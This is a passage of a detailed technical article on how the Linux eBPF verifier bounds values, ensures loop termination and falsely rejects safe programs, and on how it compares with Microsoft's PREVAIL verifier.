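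Contradictions are useful if the verifier can detect them. Narrowing is sound, which means that every value that satisfies the jump's condition remains in the narrowed description. If nothing remains, no value satisfies the condition, and the verifier can drop the branch. (Soundness proofs made with the tool Agni do not cover these states, because they assume that at least one value is possible.)

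Comparing outer limits is not enough to detect every contradiction. The tnum x10x stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13. It extends from 4 to 13 and so appears to overlap the range 7 to 9, but they have no number in common. Vishwanathan (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 1/1] bpf, verifier*, proposed a function for this, `tnum_step`, which finds the smallest member of a tnum greater than a given number *z*. A range from *L* to *U* shares a value with a tnum *t* exactly if

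L ∈ γ(t) or tnum_step(t, L) ≤ U.

For the range 7 to 9, 7 does not match x10x, and the next value that does is 12, which is greater than 9, so the verifier can drop the branch.

Sun (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v2] bpf* gives a way to find the next member after *z*. Every member of a tnum has the form *v* + *s*, where *s* uses only bits from the mask. If *z* = *v* + *d*, the next member has the smallest *s* greater than *d*. In the example, *v* is 4, the mask is binary 1001 and *d* is 3. The possible values of *s* are 0, 1, 8 and 9. The smallest above 3 is 8, so the next member is 4 + 8 = 12.

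A tnum can have 2⁶⁴ members, so the kernel can't try them all. The algorithm in the paper by Vishwanathan and colleagues treats the unknown bits like the digits of a counter and moves to the next setting. It temporarily sets known bits to 1 where needed, so that a carry passes across them to the next unknown bit, and then restores them. For x10x and 7, the carry crosses the known 1 and reaches the top bit, which gives 1100, or 12. The algorithm takes the same number of operations for every tnum. The researchers proved the function correct for 64 bits with an automatic solver and for any width with the proof checker Lean. They used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the Lean formalisation.

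They then built a complete test for contradictions between the tnum and all four ranges. It cuts the ranges into at most twelve pieces and calls `tnum_step` at most twice per piece. They added the test to a pre-release version of Linux 7.1 and ran it on 5,563 program configurations from the kernel's own tests and from Cilium. Verification took 1.48% longer on average, and the verdicts stayed the same.

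The new test helped with programs designed to trigger the problem. One had a loop of 350,000 iterations on an impossible branch, which took the ordinary verifier over its limit. With the new test, verification ended after 10 instructions. Five other safe programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected also passed. In the 5,563 configurations, however, the verifier processed almost as many instructions as before, so the complete test seems to matter for only a few programs. The kernel has adopted `tnum_step` itself, and uses it to tighten ranges and to catch cases like Cilium's, where a range and a tnum share exactly one value.

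### Numbers on a circle

Much of the difficulty with ranges arises because machine integers wrap around in a circle, so adding 1 to the largest unsigned 64-bit number gives 0. An unsigned range breaks the circle between 2⁶⁴ − 1 and 0, and a signed range breaks it on the opposite side, between the largest positive number and the most negative one. If a set of neighbouring numbers crosses a break, the range has to widen to include every 64-bit value.

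Zingerman's circular numbers, or cnums, which arrived in Linux 7.2, make no cut. A cnum is an arc of the ring with a start *b* and a length *s*, and stands for

γ(b, s) = {(b + i) mod 2⁶⁴ : 0 ≤ i ≤ s}.

A constant is an arc of length 0. The numbers from −8 to 1 form an arc that starts at 2⁶⁴ − 8 and has length 9. A single arc can also represent "anything except 5", which an ordinary range can't, by starting at 6 and wrapping round to 4.

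The kernel adds two arcs by adding their starts and their lengths. On a small ring of 16 numbers, −2 to 1 starts at 14 and has length 3, while 3 to 5 starts at 3 and has length 2. The sum starts at 17, which is 1 on this ring, and has length 5, so it runs from 1 to 6. If the combined length is too great for the ring, the result is every number. This overflow case appears in the Linux kernel's */linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026), although Yu's slides present addition as having none.

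Intersection can also lose precision, because two arcs may overlap at both ends. On the small ring, the arc from 0 to 12 and the arc from 10 round to 2 share two separate ranges, 0 to 2 and 10 to 12. One arc can't represent just those two ranges, so the kernel returns the shorter of the original arcs. Here that is the arc from 10 round to 2, which includes 13, 14 and 15 even though they aren't in the other arc.

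Two arcs, one for the whole register and one for its lower half, replaced the eight bounds and cut the numbers stored for each register from ten to six. By Yu's count, the code that kept the bounds consistent shrank from 327 lines to 2. Zingerman (2026), in *Re*, quotes an earlier message in which Yu gives this simplification as the reason for the change. Yu was less concerned with gaining precision for programs that only a fuzzer would write.

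The change did add some precision, mainly where the lower half of a register limits the whole. In a decimal analogy, the tens digit is the upper half and the last digit is the lower half. If a number lies between 11 and 58 and its last digit is 3, 4 or 5, then it lies between 13 and 55. The older code could find these limits. If the number lies between 17 and 52 with the same last digits, the true limits are 23 and 45, but the older code could not find them because no number from 17 to 19 or from 50 to 52 ends in 3, 4 or 5. According to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026), the new code handles both cases, as well as a lower half whose range wraps around.

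The same log records an early mistake in state pruning. The verifier still compared minimums and maximums to decide whether a stored state covered a new one. If an arc crosses both of the old cuts, its minimum and maximum span every number in either reading, even though the arc has a gap. The verifier could therefore treat a value in the gap as covered and skip a path it had never checked. Zingerman fixed this within days by comparing the arcs themselves, using an operation he had checked with the model checker CBMC.

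Circular numbers also include an explicit empty value, so contradictory ranges no longer produce a range whose minimum exceeds its maximum. `tnum_step` is still needed, because an arc and a tnum exchange only their outer limits, and an arc can lie entirely in a gap between the tnum's members.

### Relations between registers

Each of these descriptions covers one number, but compiled code often checks one register and then uses another calculated from it. The verifier links such registers by giving them the same identifier. According to Yu, it began linking plain copies in 2020, and in 2024 it added copies that differ by a constant.

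Suppose r6 lies between 0 and 8 and the program sets r9 to r6 + 8. The verifier links the two registers, so if the program then continues only when r6 is at most 3, the verifier also narrows r9 to between 8 and 11. Without the link, r9 would keep its range of 8 to 16. A patch by Vineet Gupta, still under discussion when Yu gave the talk in 2026, would also link registers that share only their lower 32 bits.

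Equality and constant differences are only a small part of the relationships a program may rely on. They don't help with the earlier example of copying *n* bytes to position 8 − *n*, because the position falls as the length rises, so the verifier still has to treat the position and length as independent.

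## How does the verifier make sure that a program stops?

The kernel waits at each hook until the eBPF program returns, so a program that looped forever would hang whatever the kernel was doing. Like the classic packet filter before it, eBPF at first banned backward jumps, so that a limit on a program's length also limited its running time. The length limit was 4,096 instructions until 2019.

Programmers who needed a loop had the compiler unroll it, which means writing out the body once for each iteration. This works only if the compiler can determine the number of iterations in advance, and it makes the program longer. According to Fastabend (2018), developers wrote unnatural code and tried version after version until the compiler produced code the verifier accepted.

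A program's length, the number of instructions the verifier processes, and the number the processor executes in one run are different quantities. If two branches lead to the same 100 instructions, the verifier may process those instructions twice, although each run executes them only once. According to a summary of the 2019 developers' conference bpfconf, the verifier always processes more instructions than the longest run executes if the program has no loops. The kernel's documentation once stated that the goal for loops was to guarantee that the program ends in less than 4,096 instructions. In April 2019, a documentation patch replaced that figure with the verifier's own budget of one million processed instructions.

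Calls between functions have a separate limit. In Linux 6.17, the verifier checks at load time that a program nests calls at most eight functions deep, including the main function. A program can also make a tail call, which replaces it with another program and doesn't return. The kernel counts tail calls while the programs run. After 33, further tail calls have no effect and the current program continues, so a chain contains at most 34 programs.

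### Simulating every iteration

In Linux 5.3, Starovoitov allowed backward jumps and made the verifier simulate every iteration. The loop below adds up *N* eight-byte numbers stored in a map value. At the start, r6 points to the first number, and the total in r7 and the counter in r8 are 0.

| No. | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 8 bytes at r6 | Load a number |
| 2 | r7 += r1 | Add it to the total |
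| 3 | r6 += 8 | Move to the next number |
| 4 | r8 += 1 | Count the iteration |
| 5 | if r8 < *N* go to 1 | Repeat |

In each iteration, the verifier checks that the load stays inside the map value. It can also work out the result of the comparison, because it tracks the exact value of r8. But r8 is different every time, so no earlier state covers a later one and state pruning can't shorten the loop. The loop is always five instructions long, so the verifier has to process 5*N* instructions for *N* numbers. That makes 500 for 100 numbers and 50,000 for 10,000, and the budget runs out just below 200,000 numbers.

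Nesting loops multiplies the number of instructions the verifier processes. If *N* = 100 for this loop and an outer loop repeats it 100 times, the verifier processes about 50,000 instructions. Adding a third loop that also runs 100 times brings the total to about 5 million, five times the limit.

A loop whose bound comes from data can take the verifier just as much work to check. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes a program that scans a packet up to the length stated in its header. The length is a 16-bit number, so the verifier has to allow for 65,535 iterations, and 16 instructions per iteration are enough to exceed the budget. *Loops in BPF* suggests scanning at most 100 bytes, which is often enough but changes what the program does.

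The verifier also looks for infinite loops. If a path returns to an instruction in exactly the same state as before, it would repeat forever, so the verifier rejects the program with the message `infinite loop detected`. This check misses a loop that keeps counting upwards, because its state never repeats. The verifier rejects that program when the analysis reaches the million-instruction limit.

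In Linux 5.3, the same limit also restricted how long loops could run. The verifier uses a checkpoint to end a path only after all paths from that checkpoint have finished, so no run can go through the same simulated step twice. A run could therefore execute at most a million of the program's own instructions, or 34 million in a full chain of tail calls. These totals don't include the time spent inside helpers.

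These changes do not apply to programs loaded by unprivileged users. In Linux 5.3, the verifier still rejects backward jumps in those programs and limits them to 4,096 instructions. It also stores fewer checkpoints for them, so it has fewer chances to prune paths.

### Counting at run time

Later kernels added loops that stop because the kernel counts their iterations or checks a clock. For these loops, the verifier only has to show that they are safe however many times they repeat.

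| Form | Since Linux | What the verifier checks at load time | What stops the loop at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bpf_loop` helper | 5.17 | The function that the helper calls in each iteration | The helper, after the requested number of calls, at most 8,388,608 |
| Open-coded iterator | 6.4 | The loop body and the code after it | The iterator, when it has no more elements |
| `may_goto` instruction | 6.9 | Both staying in the loop and leaving it | A hidden counter, or a clock on some processors |

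With an open-coded iterator, the program calls a kernel function that returns either the next element or null. The array program could use one to get each index *i* from 0 to *N* − 1 and add the number at offset 8*i*. At the call, the verifier first assumes that the result is null and follows the rest of the program to its exit. It then assumes that there is another element, with *i* anywhere from 0 to *N* − 1, and checks that the load stays in bounds for every such *i*.

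When the simulation returns to the call, the total is an unknown number instead of 0, so the verifier goes through the body again. The next time, the total is still an unknown number, so the stored state covers the new state. The verifier processes the body twice whether the array has 100 numbers or a million. If two such loops are nested, it goes through the inner body a handful of times instead of *N*² times.

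The matching state shows that further iterations are safe, but not that the loop ends. In an ordinary loop, a repeated state could mean that the loop runs forever. Here, the verifier relies on the iterator eventually returning null, which the kernel code that implements the iterator must ensure.

Some loops, such as those that follow pointers through a linked list or wait for a lock, have no natural iterator. For these, C programmers can use the macros `cond_break` and `can_loop`, which produce a `may_goto` instruction. The verifier treats this instruction as a conditional jump that could go either way. The kernel then replaces it with a few instructions that decrement a hidden counter on the stack and exit the loop when it reaches zero. A loop that uses its own counter as an array index may still take a lot of computation to verify, because that counter can have a new exact value in each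 iteration.

The first version of `may_goto` allowed 8,388,608 iterations, which an empty loop used up in 3 milliseconds. *Timed may_goto* (Dwivedi, 2025) replaced this with a 250-millisecond time limit, because programs that wait for locks need longer. Reading the clock in every iteration would be slow, so the program reads it only once every 65,535 iterations. An empty loop then takes 0.42 nanoseconds per iteration instead of 0.36, and completes about 590 million iterations before it stops. The time limit at first worked only on x86 processors. *bpf, riscv* (Jiang, 2026) added it for RISC-V with the same limit.

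The time limit is approximate. In Dwivedi's code, the first clock reading only records the start time, and the second comes 65,535 iterations later. If each iteration takes 10 microseconds, the loop runs for about 1.3 seconds before the kernel can stop it. The program also has to handle a loop that ends early. The kernel remains safe, but a sum over an array might leave out some of the numbers. Once the loop reaches the time limit, all later `may_goto` loops in the same function call end immediately.

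### Programs that stop too late

In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that passes the verifier but can run for a practically unlimited time. It nests calls to `bpf_loop`, and the innermost function reads and writes random entries of a map. They ran it for 800 seconds. It stayed inside an RCU read section throughout, which delays the freeing of kernel objects, and the kernel reported stalls. They calculated that with more nesting and tail calls, such a program could run for millions of years.

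Each level of nesting can multiply the running time by 8,388,608. If the innermost call takes one nanosecond, one level takes about 8 milliseconds, two take 20 hours and three take almost 19,000 years. The limit of eight nested functions allows seven levels. Even modest loop counts can make a program slow. *When BPF programs need to die*, by Sahu and Williams, reports that a loop of 1,000 iterations around one of 100,000 takes about two minutes when it prints a short message each time.

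Jia and colleagues count this as a failure of the verifier's termination guarantee, although strictly speaking it isn't one, since the program would eventually stop. The guarantee exists to keep the kernel from hanging, and for that purpose a program that runs for years is as bad as one that never ends. *Safe and Efficient Remote Application Code Execution on Disaggregated NVM Storage* (2020) had already warned that proving termination would not be enough in practice.

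The 250-millisecond limit on `may_goto` doesn't solve this, because it applies separately to each function call and a program can make many calls. Dwivedi deferred a limit on the whole program to later work on cancellation, which means forcing a running program to end. *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years* (Alden, 2024) reports that Starovoitov said "not everything can be done statically" and also expected run-time timeouts and safe cancellation to become necessary.

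The kernel can't simply kill an eBPF program, because the program may hold locks or references that nobody would then release. In *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, Alden (2025) describes a prototype by Juntong Deng that records these resources while the program runs. The verifier calculates how many a program can hold at once, and the kernel reserves a table of that size. Each call that acquires or releases a resource updates the table, so the kernel could clean up at any point. Deng's code uses annotations on kfuncs, which included 39 pairs of acquire and release functions in Linux 6.13. Helpers lack these annotations, so developers would have to add the information by hand. A reader of Alden's article objected that releasing a lock in the middle of an update could leave the protected data in an inconsistent state.

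Sahu's "fast-path" proposal instead makes the program run to its own exit as fast as possible. The kernel replaces the program's calls to most helpers with stubs that return an error at once, but keeps the calls that release resources. Suppose a program has acquired one object and is about to acquire a second when the kernel begins terminating it. The second call fails, and the program takes its existing error path, which releases the first object. The verifier has already checked this path, so the kernel needs no separate record of resources. A loop helper ends early when the function it calls returns 1, so a stub can stop the loop too.

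This method requires every function that acquires a resource to be able to report failure, but `bpf_spin_lock` can't. According to Sahu and Williams, programs would have to start checking whether they got the lock. The method also can't shorten a delay in the kernel's own code, such as a slow search in a helper function.

Something also has to decide when a program has run too long. A reply on the kernel mailing list argued for separating that decision from the clean-up, since a timer or a clock reading could work with any clean-up method. In a later version by Sahu and Chintamaneni, the trigger is the kernel's existing detector for processors that are stuck in kernel code. The handler needs at least one free processor, so it can't help if eBPF programs have blocked them all. (Rex and KFlex, two research systems, build forced termination into the design, with *Safe and usable kernel extensions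 with Rex* (2025) using timers and KFlex adding cancellation points to loops.)

### Working out a loop's range without simulating it

`bpf_loop` and open-coded iterators make loops quick to verify, but programmers have to write those loops in a special way. According to LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026), the verifier still went through a plain `for` loop one iteration at a time. Compilers avoid this with scalar evolution, which calculates a loop variable's range from its start, step and bound. A session at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2019) proposed using it in the verifier, and Zingerman (2026) presented a prototype in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*.

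Before the simulation, the prototype finds each loop and the conditional jump that decides whether to continue it. It then goes through the body with symbols instead of numbers. If every path returns to the start of the loop with the same expression for a register, such as r8 + 1, the register grows by the same step *s* in each iteration. After *k* iterations, its value is

rₖ = r₀ + k · s.

In the array program, the step is 1 for the counter and 8 for the pointer. If one branch of the body added 1 to a register and another added 2, the prototype would treat the register as unknown.

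When the simulation reaches the loop, the verifier has the starting value and can solve the loop's condition for *k*. Zingerman's example counts *i* from 0 while *i* is less than 1,000, so the loop runs at most 1,000 times. The value of *i* is between 0 and 1,000 at the start of the loop, between 0 and 999 inside the body, and between 1 and 1,000 after the increment. The starting state covers this last range, so the verifier finishes after two visits instead of 1,000. It also establishes that *i* is exactly 1,000 after the loop.

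Unlike a match in an iterator loop, this calculation shows that the loop ends. However, the work of verifying the loop no longer depends on the bound, so a loop with a trillion iterations would take no more work to verify than one with ten. The million-instruction budget would not limit how long such loops run.

Registers without a formula caused an unexpected problem. Suppose the loop also changes a register *p* irregularly, giving it a new value in each iteration. Because the verifier has widened *i*, it now has to assume that the loop could end after any iteration. It therefore explores the code after the loop 1,000 times, each time with a different *p*. Zingerman solved this by making the verifier count down the calculated number of iterations and follow the exit only at zero. This leaves a single exit, but the verifier once again has to simulate every iteration.

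He is considering whether the verifier should use the new method only when every changing register has a formula, or treat any changing register without one as completely unknown. The second option would keep the amount of work constant but might reject safe programs.

Zingerman tested the prototype on 6,705 programs. For 382 of them, the verifier had to process more than 10,000 instructions. Of these, the number of processed instructions fell by more than half for 89 programs and by 10–50% for another 54. In the best cases, it fell from 230,000–340,000 to 10,000–41,000. But 38 programs that had passed before now failed, five of them because they reached the million-instruction limit. Four versions of a start-up routine from one task scheduler still passed, but their instruction counts rose by 5 to 11 times the earlier number.

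Most of the prototype's gaps only made it less useful. For example, it did not support signed or 32-bit comparisons, and it found no formula for a variable that the loop sets equal to its counter. But one gap could have made it unsound. The prototype assumed that no other pointer changes a register's saved copy on the stack. If one does, the calculated range is wrong.

Part of this work has since entered bpf-next, the Linux kernel branch that collects changes for a future release. According to its log, the verifier in this branch supports 32-bit loop counters that the program extends to 64 bits. It also uses scalar evolution to find linked registers, and the shared identifiers it previously used for this have been removed. In November 2026, the branch had just taken in fixes from the fourth test version of Linux 7.4, so its new features would normally reach users in the release after 7.4.

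## Why are safe programs rejected, and would a stronger analysis accept them?

The verifier keeps a separate range for each number, so it has to reject the earlier program that copies *n* bytes to position 8 − *n*. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a larger case, a program that packs two stack traces into an 800-byte map value. A stack trace lists the functions active at one moment. The helper `bpf_get_stack` writes a trace of limited length to a given address and returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative error code. The program first stores the trace of the user's process at the start of the map value, then stores the kernel's trace directly after it, in the remaining space.

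| Step | Real value | Verifier's range |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first trace, at most 800 bytes, and exit on an error | length *u*, from 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 |
| Choose the start of the second trace | *u* | 0 to 800 |
| Choose the limit for the second trace | 800 − *u* | 0 to 800 |
| Add start and limit to find the furthest possible end | always 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

The second trace can never go past byte 800, but the verifier has to allow for it ending at byte 1,600. That could happen only if the first trace filled the buffer and still left 800 bytes for the second.

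Checking the sum first doesn't help. If the program adds the start and the limit and exits when the sum is greater than 800, the verifier narrows the range of the register that contains the sum, but not the ranges of the two registers passed to the helper.

Programmers have to make the two ranges safe independently. They could limit each trace to 400 bytes, so that the second starts no later than byte 400, but a long user trace would then be cut off even if the kernel's trace were short. Or they could keep the code and enlarge the buffer to 1,600 bytes, though the program would never use more than half of it.

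### Checks that the compiler hides

Some safe programs are rejected because the compiler changes the form of a check that the verifier would have accepted. Alan Jowett of Microsoft explains in *LLVM improvements for BPF verification* (Alden, 2024) that developers have had many years to refine the optimisations in LLVM, the framework behind clang. LLVM quite often produces correct bytecode that the verifier can't follow.

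Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduce a case from Stack Overflow. A program takes a pointer to either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header and adds that header's length to find the UDP header. It compares the result with the end of the packet, then reads the port number. In the bytecode, the verifier followed a path on which the register held the number 40, the length of an IPv6 header, instead of a packet pointer, so it rejected the read, although the source code checks the pointer three lines earlier. The eventual fix changed the bytecode the compiler produced without changing the program's logic.

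Switching off optimisation can cause the same error. In another of their cases, a short program reads a permitted field of its context, but clang's unoptimised output turns the address into a value that the verifier treats as a number. A different compiler flag solves the problem.

The verifier has also failed to recognise equivalent forms of the same check. Gershuni, Amit and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, found that it had once recognised the test `data + X > data_end` but not `data + X <= data_end`, although both give the same information and a compiler may choose either.

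### Budgets and kernel updates

The verifier rejects other safe programs because it reaches its limit of one million processed instructions. Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a test with a series of random two-way branches, each of which may add a different power of two to a register. Every path produces a different number, so the verifier finds no matching states that would let it prune a path. It processed 24,584 instructions for 12 branches and 393,224 for 16, and it reached the limit with 18.

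A program that passes on one kernel may exceed the limit on the next. Kernel developers regularly fix soundness bugs in the verifier, and the fixes often make it explore more states. Bauer (2021), in *Verifier rejects previously accepted program*, reported a load balancer that passed on Linux 5.10 but failed on 5.15 after the verifier had processed 1,000,001 instructions, apparently because of one complicated loop.

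Even a routine update within one kernel series can have this effect. In Debian's *Bug#1003844* (2022), a user reported that Cilium could no longer load its programs after an upgrade of the 4.19 kernel package. This made a cluster of machines unusable, and returning to the older package fixed it.

False rejections don't endanger the kernel's memory, but they can take a service offline. A reboot triggered the later Cilium failure, which stemmed from contradictory ranges on an impossible branch. eBPF programs don't survive a reboot, so Cilium has to load them again, and the verifier has to check them again. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, the verifier rejected valid networking programs, and an entire cluster lost its connectivity. The commit that Starovoitov and Zingerman approved as a fix shows that the code was ordinary and compared a packet's mark with three constants, one after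 another.

### What 235 rejections had in common

Zheng and colleagues collected 936 reports of rejected programs from Stack Overflow, GitHub issues, GitHub commits and the kernel's own tests. They tried to rebuild the programs with clang 18 and load them on Linux 6.15.11. The verifier rejected 235, and they dropped the rest because the programs passed, needed a special environment or came without enough source code.

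In 191 of the 235 cases (81%), the developer's repair changed the program's source. The source was correct in the other 44, and the repair was in the compiler in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier in 12. Among the 191, the most common mistakes were using a number as an offset or length without limiting it (24 cases), misusing a dynptr, a kernel object that describes a piece of memory (23), reading a packet without a check on every path (22) and forgetting a null check (19).

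The 81% figure can include safe programs, so it is not the share of rejected programs that were unsafe. If a developer adds a redundant check to a safe program to satisfy the verifier, this method counts the case as a program bug because the repair is in the source. The kernel's tests also raise the figure, since developers write many of them to confirm that the verifier rejects bad code. The sample also leaves out safe programs that older kernels rejected but newer ones accept.

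The study gives firmer evidence about error messages, which name the instruction where the verifier stopped, though the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier. In the UDP example, the message points to the read on line 270 of the source, but the code that selects the pointer starts on line 263. The developer has to connect the two by reading a log of register states.

The wording of an error message narrows down the cause of a rejection only a little. With register numbers and offsets replaced by placeholders, the 235 rejections had 82 different messages. The most frequent, `invalid mem access 'scalar'`, appeared in 28 rejections, which had nine different causes. In 47% of cases, the error code was the general one for an invalid argument.

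Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the required fact was still established and the point where it was lost. They also tested whether its output helps language models repair programs. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi has since redesigned the kernel's own messages for Linux 7.3, adding source annotations and the sequence of events that led to the failure (Linux kernel, *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*, 2026). The new messages should make programs easier to repair, but they don't make the verifier accept any more of them.

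### What developers give up

Gershuni and colleagues searched the histories of several eBPF projects for changes that developers had made only to get past the verifier. They found nine commits that worked around the verifier's imprecision and six that worked around its complexity limit. Developers had inserted redundant checks, moved conditions later in the program and lowered loop bounds.

Some of these changes reduced what the programs could do. IPv6 packets can carry a chain of extension headers, limited only by the packet's size. Cilium's loop over that chain had several branches, so its developers stopped it after four headers, and the program could not process packets with more. Another Cilium loop searched a cache for a list of address prefixes. The developers had to find a workable list length by experiment, then shorten the list when the surrounding code became more complicated,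 which reduced performance somewhat.

Alden reports that developers also write parts of a program in BPF assembly so that the optimiser can't change them. This lets developers choose the exact instructions the verifier will check, but they lose much of the convenience of C.

### Joining paths instead of following each one

Gershuni and colleagues built another verifier, PREVAIL, to reduce both kinds of rejection. Like the Linux verifier, it simulates a program using descriptions of possible values. But where two paths meet, it joins their descriptions into one that covers both, then continues with that description instead of following each path separately.

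In the test with 18 random branches, PREVAIL's method needs only one description at each point in the program, whereas the Linux verifier has to follow 262,144 paths. The description gives the range of values the register can hold, which is 0 to 1 after the first branch, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 262,143 after the eighteenth.

Loops need a further step. Take a loop that starts with *i* = 0 and adds 1 as long as *i* is less than 100:

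1. On the first visit to the start of the loop, *i* is 0.
2. After one iteration *i* is 1, and joining this with the earlier value gives 0 to 1.
3. Another iteration would give 0 to 2, then 0 to 3, and so on. The analyser sees that the upper limit keeps growing and drops it. This is called widening, and it leaves "0 or more".
4. The loop condition limits *i* to between 0 and 99 inside the body. After the addition, *i* is between 1 and 100.
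5. The description "0 or more" already covers 1 to 100, so nothing changes any more. The analyser has reached a fixed point.

The result covers every iteration, and the analysis would need the same number of visits if the limit were a million. A comparison of the two verifiers presented at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source software conference, also lists narrowing among PREVAIL's methods. Narrowing reapplies the loop's condition to recover bounds that widening dropped. Here it would bring the range at the start of the loop back to 0 to 100.

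As with Linux's iterator loops, this doesn't show that the loop ends, and the 2019 version of PREVAIL made no claim about termination.

### Differences between variables

Joining throws information away, so PREVAIL needs better descriptions to compensate. It uses the zone domain, which stores limits on the difference between two variables:

x − y ≤ c,

where *c* is a constant. Ordinary ranges are a special case in which *y* is always zero. Two limits with a variable in common can be added. From x − y ≤ a and y − z ≤ b it follows that x − z ≤ a + b.

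Packet checks show why this is useful. PREVAIL stores a pointer as a memory region and an offset, and treats the packet's end as another variable, *end*. Suppose r5 contains an offset into the packet. The program sets r2 to r5 + 8 and exits if r2 is greater than *end*. On the path that continues,

r5 − r2 ≤ −8 and r2 − end ≤ 0, so r5 − end ≤ −8.

An 8-byte write at offset r5 therefore stays inside the packet, whatever the packet's length. The Linux verifier uses a special rule for packet pointers to establish this, while PREVAIL uses the same arithmetic as for everything else.

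PREVAIL can also preserve the difference between two registers when it joins paths. If one path sets r1 to 1 and r2 to 5, and another sets them to 11 and 15, the joined ranges are 1 to 11 for r1 and 5 to 15 for r2. The ranges alone would allow r2 to be smaller than r1, but PREVAIL also keeps the fact that r2 − r1 is 4, since this is true on both paths.

PREVAIL tracks values saved on the stack in the same way as registers. It checks that each access to a packet or map stays in bounds, but does not track the contents. It also handles bit operations crudely. For example, after a bitwise "and" with a positive number, it records little more than an upper limit. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that PREVAIL does not track bit patterns. A range and a bit pattern therefore cannot contradict each other the way they did in Cilium's case, but PREVAIL loses facts that the Linux verifier would keep.

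### PREVAIL against Linux in 2019

Gershuni and colleagues tested PREVAIL on 192 programs from six collections, including Linux's samples, Cilium and the virtual switch Open vSwitch. They ran it with several domains:

| Domain | Facts it can store | Result on 192 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | limits on single variables | failed to prove 64 |
| Zone | limits on x − y as well | proved all but one |
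| Octagon | limits on x + y as well | proved all but one |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | failed on 21 that the zone domain proved |

Polyhedra can express everything the other three can. They did worse because the software used 64-bit coefficients and dropped an inequality when a coefficient became too large.

With the zone domain, PREVAIL took at most 5.2 seconds per program and processed about 1,500 instructions per second on average. The Linux 4.19 verifier was faster on every program. Memory was a bigger obstacle, because PREVAIL used around 1.5 gigabytes for the largest programs, which Gershuni and colleagues considered unacceptable inside a kernel. They suggested that the user could compute the fixed point and the kernel only check it, similar to proof-carrying code.

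All 192 programs had already passed the Linux verifier, so testing them could not show whether PREVAIL accepts programs that Linux rejects. To test this, the researchers went back to the commits in which developers had changed their code. PREVAIL proved the original program safe in all nine cases of lost precision and all six cases that had hit the complexity limit. Linux was certain to fail these cases, so the results show that PREVAIL can help, but not how often.

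Another test used a program that compares two pairs of strings, one after the other. Each comparison can end at any character, so the number of paths grows with the square of the string length. The Linux verifier reached its limit at 69 characters, while PREVAIL's running time grew in proportion to the length. PREVAIL also verified six new programs with variable loop bounds in less than 0.3 seconds each. Linux accepted no loops at the time, so a comparison today would probably be closer.

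### Can PREVAIL accept the 800-byte program?

Proving the two-trace program safe requires the fact that the start *o* and the limit *n* add up to 800. The zone domain cannot represent this fact because it stores only differences.

No combination of limits on differences can replace a limit on the sum *o* + *n*. The program can produce *o* = 0 with *n* = 800, and *o* = 800 with *n* = 0. Any correct limits must allow both pairs, so they must let *o* and *n* each reach 800 and let *o* − *n* range from −800 to 800. But *o* = 800 with *n* = 800 also satisfies all of these limits, because the difference is 0. An analysis that uses only the zone domain therefore has to allow for a write that ends at byte 1,600, just as Linux does.

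The octagon domain can express the missing fact, *o* + *n* ≤ 800. It stores −*n* as a separate variable, so the sum becomes a difference, *o* − (−*n*) ≤ 800. This doubles the number of variables and makes the analysis slower.

Octagons, which can also bound the sum of two variables, proved no more of the 192 programs safe than zones did, which was one reason for choosing zones. But the Linux verifier would have rejected a program whose safety depended on such a sum, so the 192 are unlikely to include one. The benchmark may therefore understate how much sums matter.

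Multiplication causes a similar problem. In the earlier program that adds up an array, the pointer's offset is 8 times the counter, so the difference between them is not fixed. After widening, the zone domain would have no upper limit for the pointer, even though the loop condition limits the counter. The zone domain could find the limit if the program calculated each offset from the counter or compared the pointer itself with the end of the array.

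Stronger domains would handle more of these cases, but each has its own gaps. Cai and colleagues consider zones, octagons and polyhedra all impractical inside the kernel because they run too slowly and would add too much code. They instead keep the kernel's analysis simple and attach a proof to the program where that analysis fails.

### PREVAIL on Windows

PREVAIL is mainly used outside Linux. In 2021, Microsoft released eBPF for Windows, an open-source project that runs eBPF programs in the Windows kernel and checks them with PREVAIL. PREVAIL runs in a system service outside the kernel, so its memory use matters less and a bug that crashes it doesn't crash the machine, but the kernel has to rely on the service's result.

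Since 2019, PREVAIL's developers have removed a general-purpose intermediate language, which reduced memory use, and added support for 32-bit arithmetic. In 2021 they added a termination check, which treats the number of executed instructions as a variable and requires it to stay below 100,000. According to PREVAIL's 2026 release notes, the zone domain is now the only domain available.

PREVAIL's developers also test it on a wider range of programs. In February they added samples from Cilium, Falco (a security monitor) and Katran (Facebook's load balancer), according to a build record on Coveralls (2026), a service that measures test coverage. Each test that PREVAIL is known to fail is labeled with the kind of weakness, such as type tracking or bounds tracking. PREVAIL evidently still can't prove that some programs people run on Linux are safe.

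PREVAIL's record on soundness is also mixed. Gershuni and colleagues proved that their analysis accepts only safe programs, but the proof covers a simplified language with unlimited integers and a read-only context, and the software includes much that the proof leaves out. PREVAIL let programs write to the context without tracking the change, according to *CVE-2026-53671* in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. An attacker could replace the address of the packet with any other address, load it back as a packet pointer and use it, and PREVAIL would report the program as safe. A second error also let faulty programs pass (OSV, *CVE-2026-53706*, 2026). Version 0.2.4 fixes both.

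The 2026 release notes list further fixes. PREVAIL had kept outdated register contents after function calls, which could allow a program to use freed memory. It had also ignored the width of some 32-bit comparisons, and an unstable widening step could keep the analysis from finishing. PREVAIL's cleaner theory has therefore not prevented the kinds of mistakes that also occur in the Linux verifier.

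### Why Linux still follows each path

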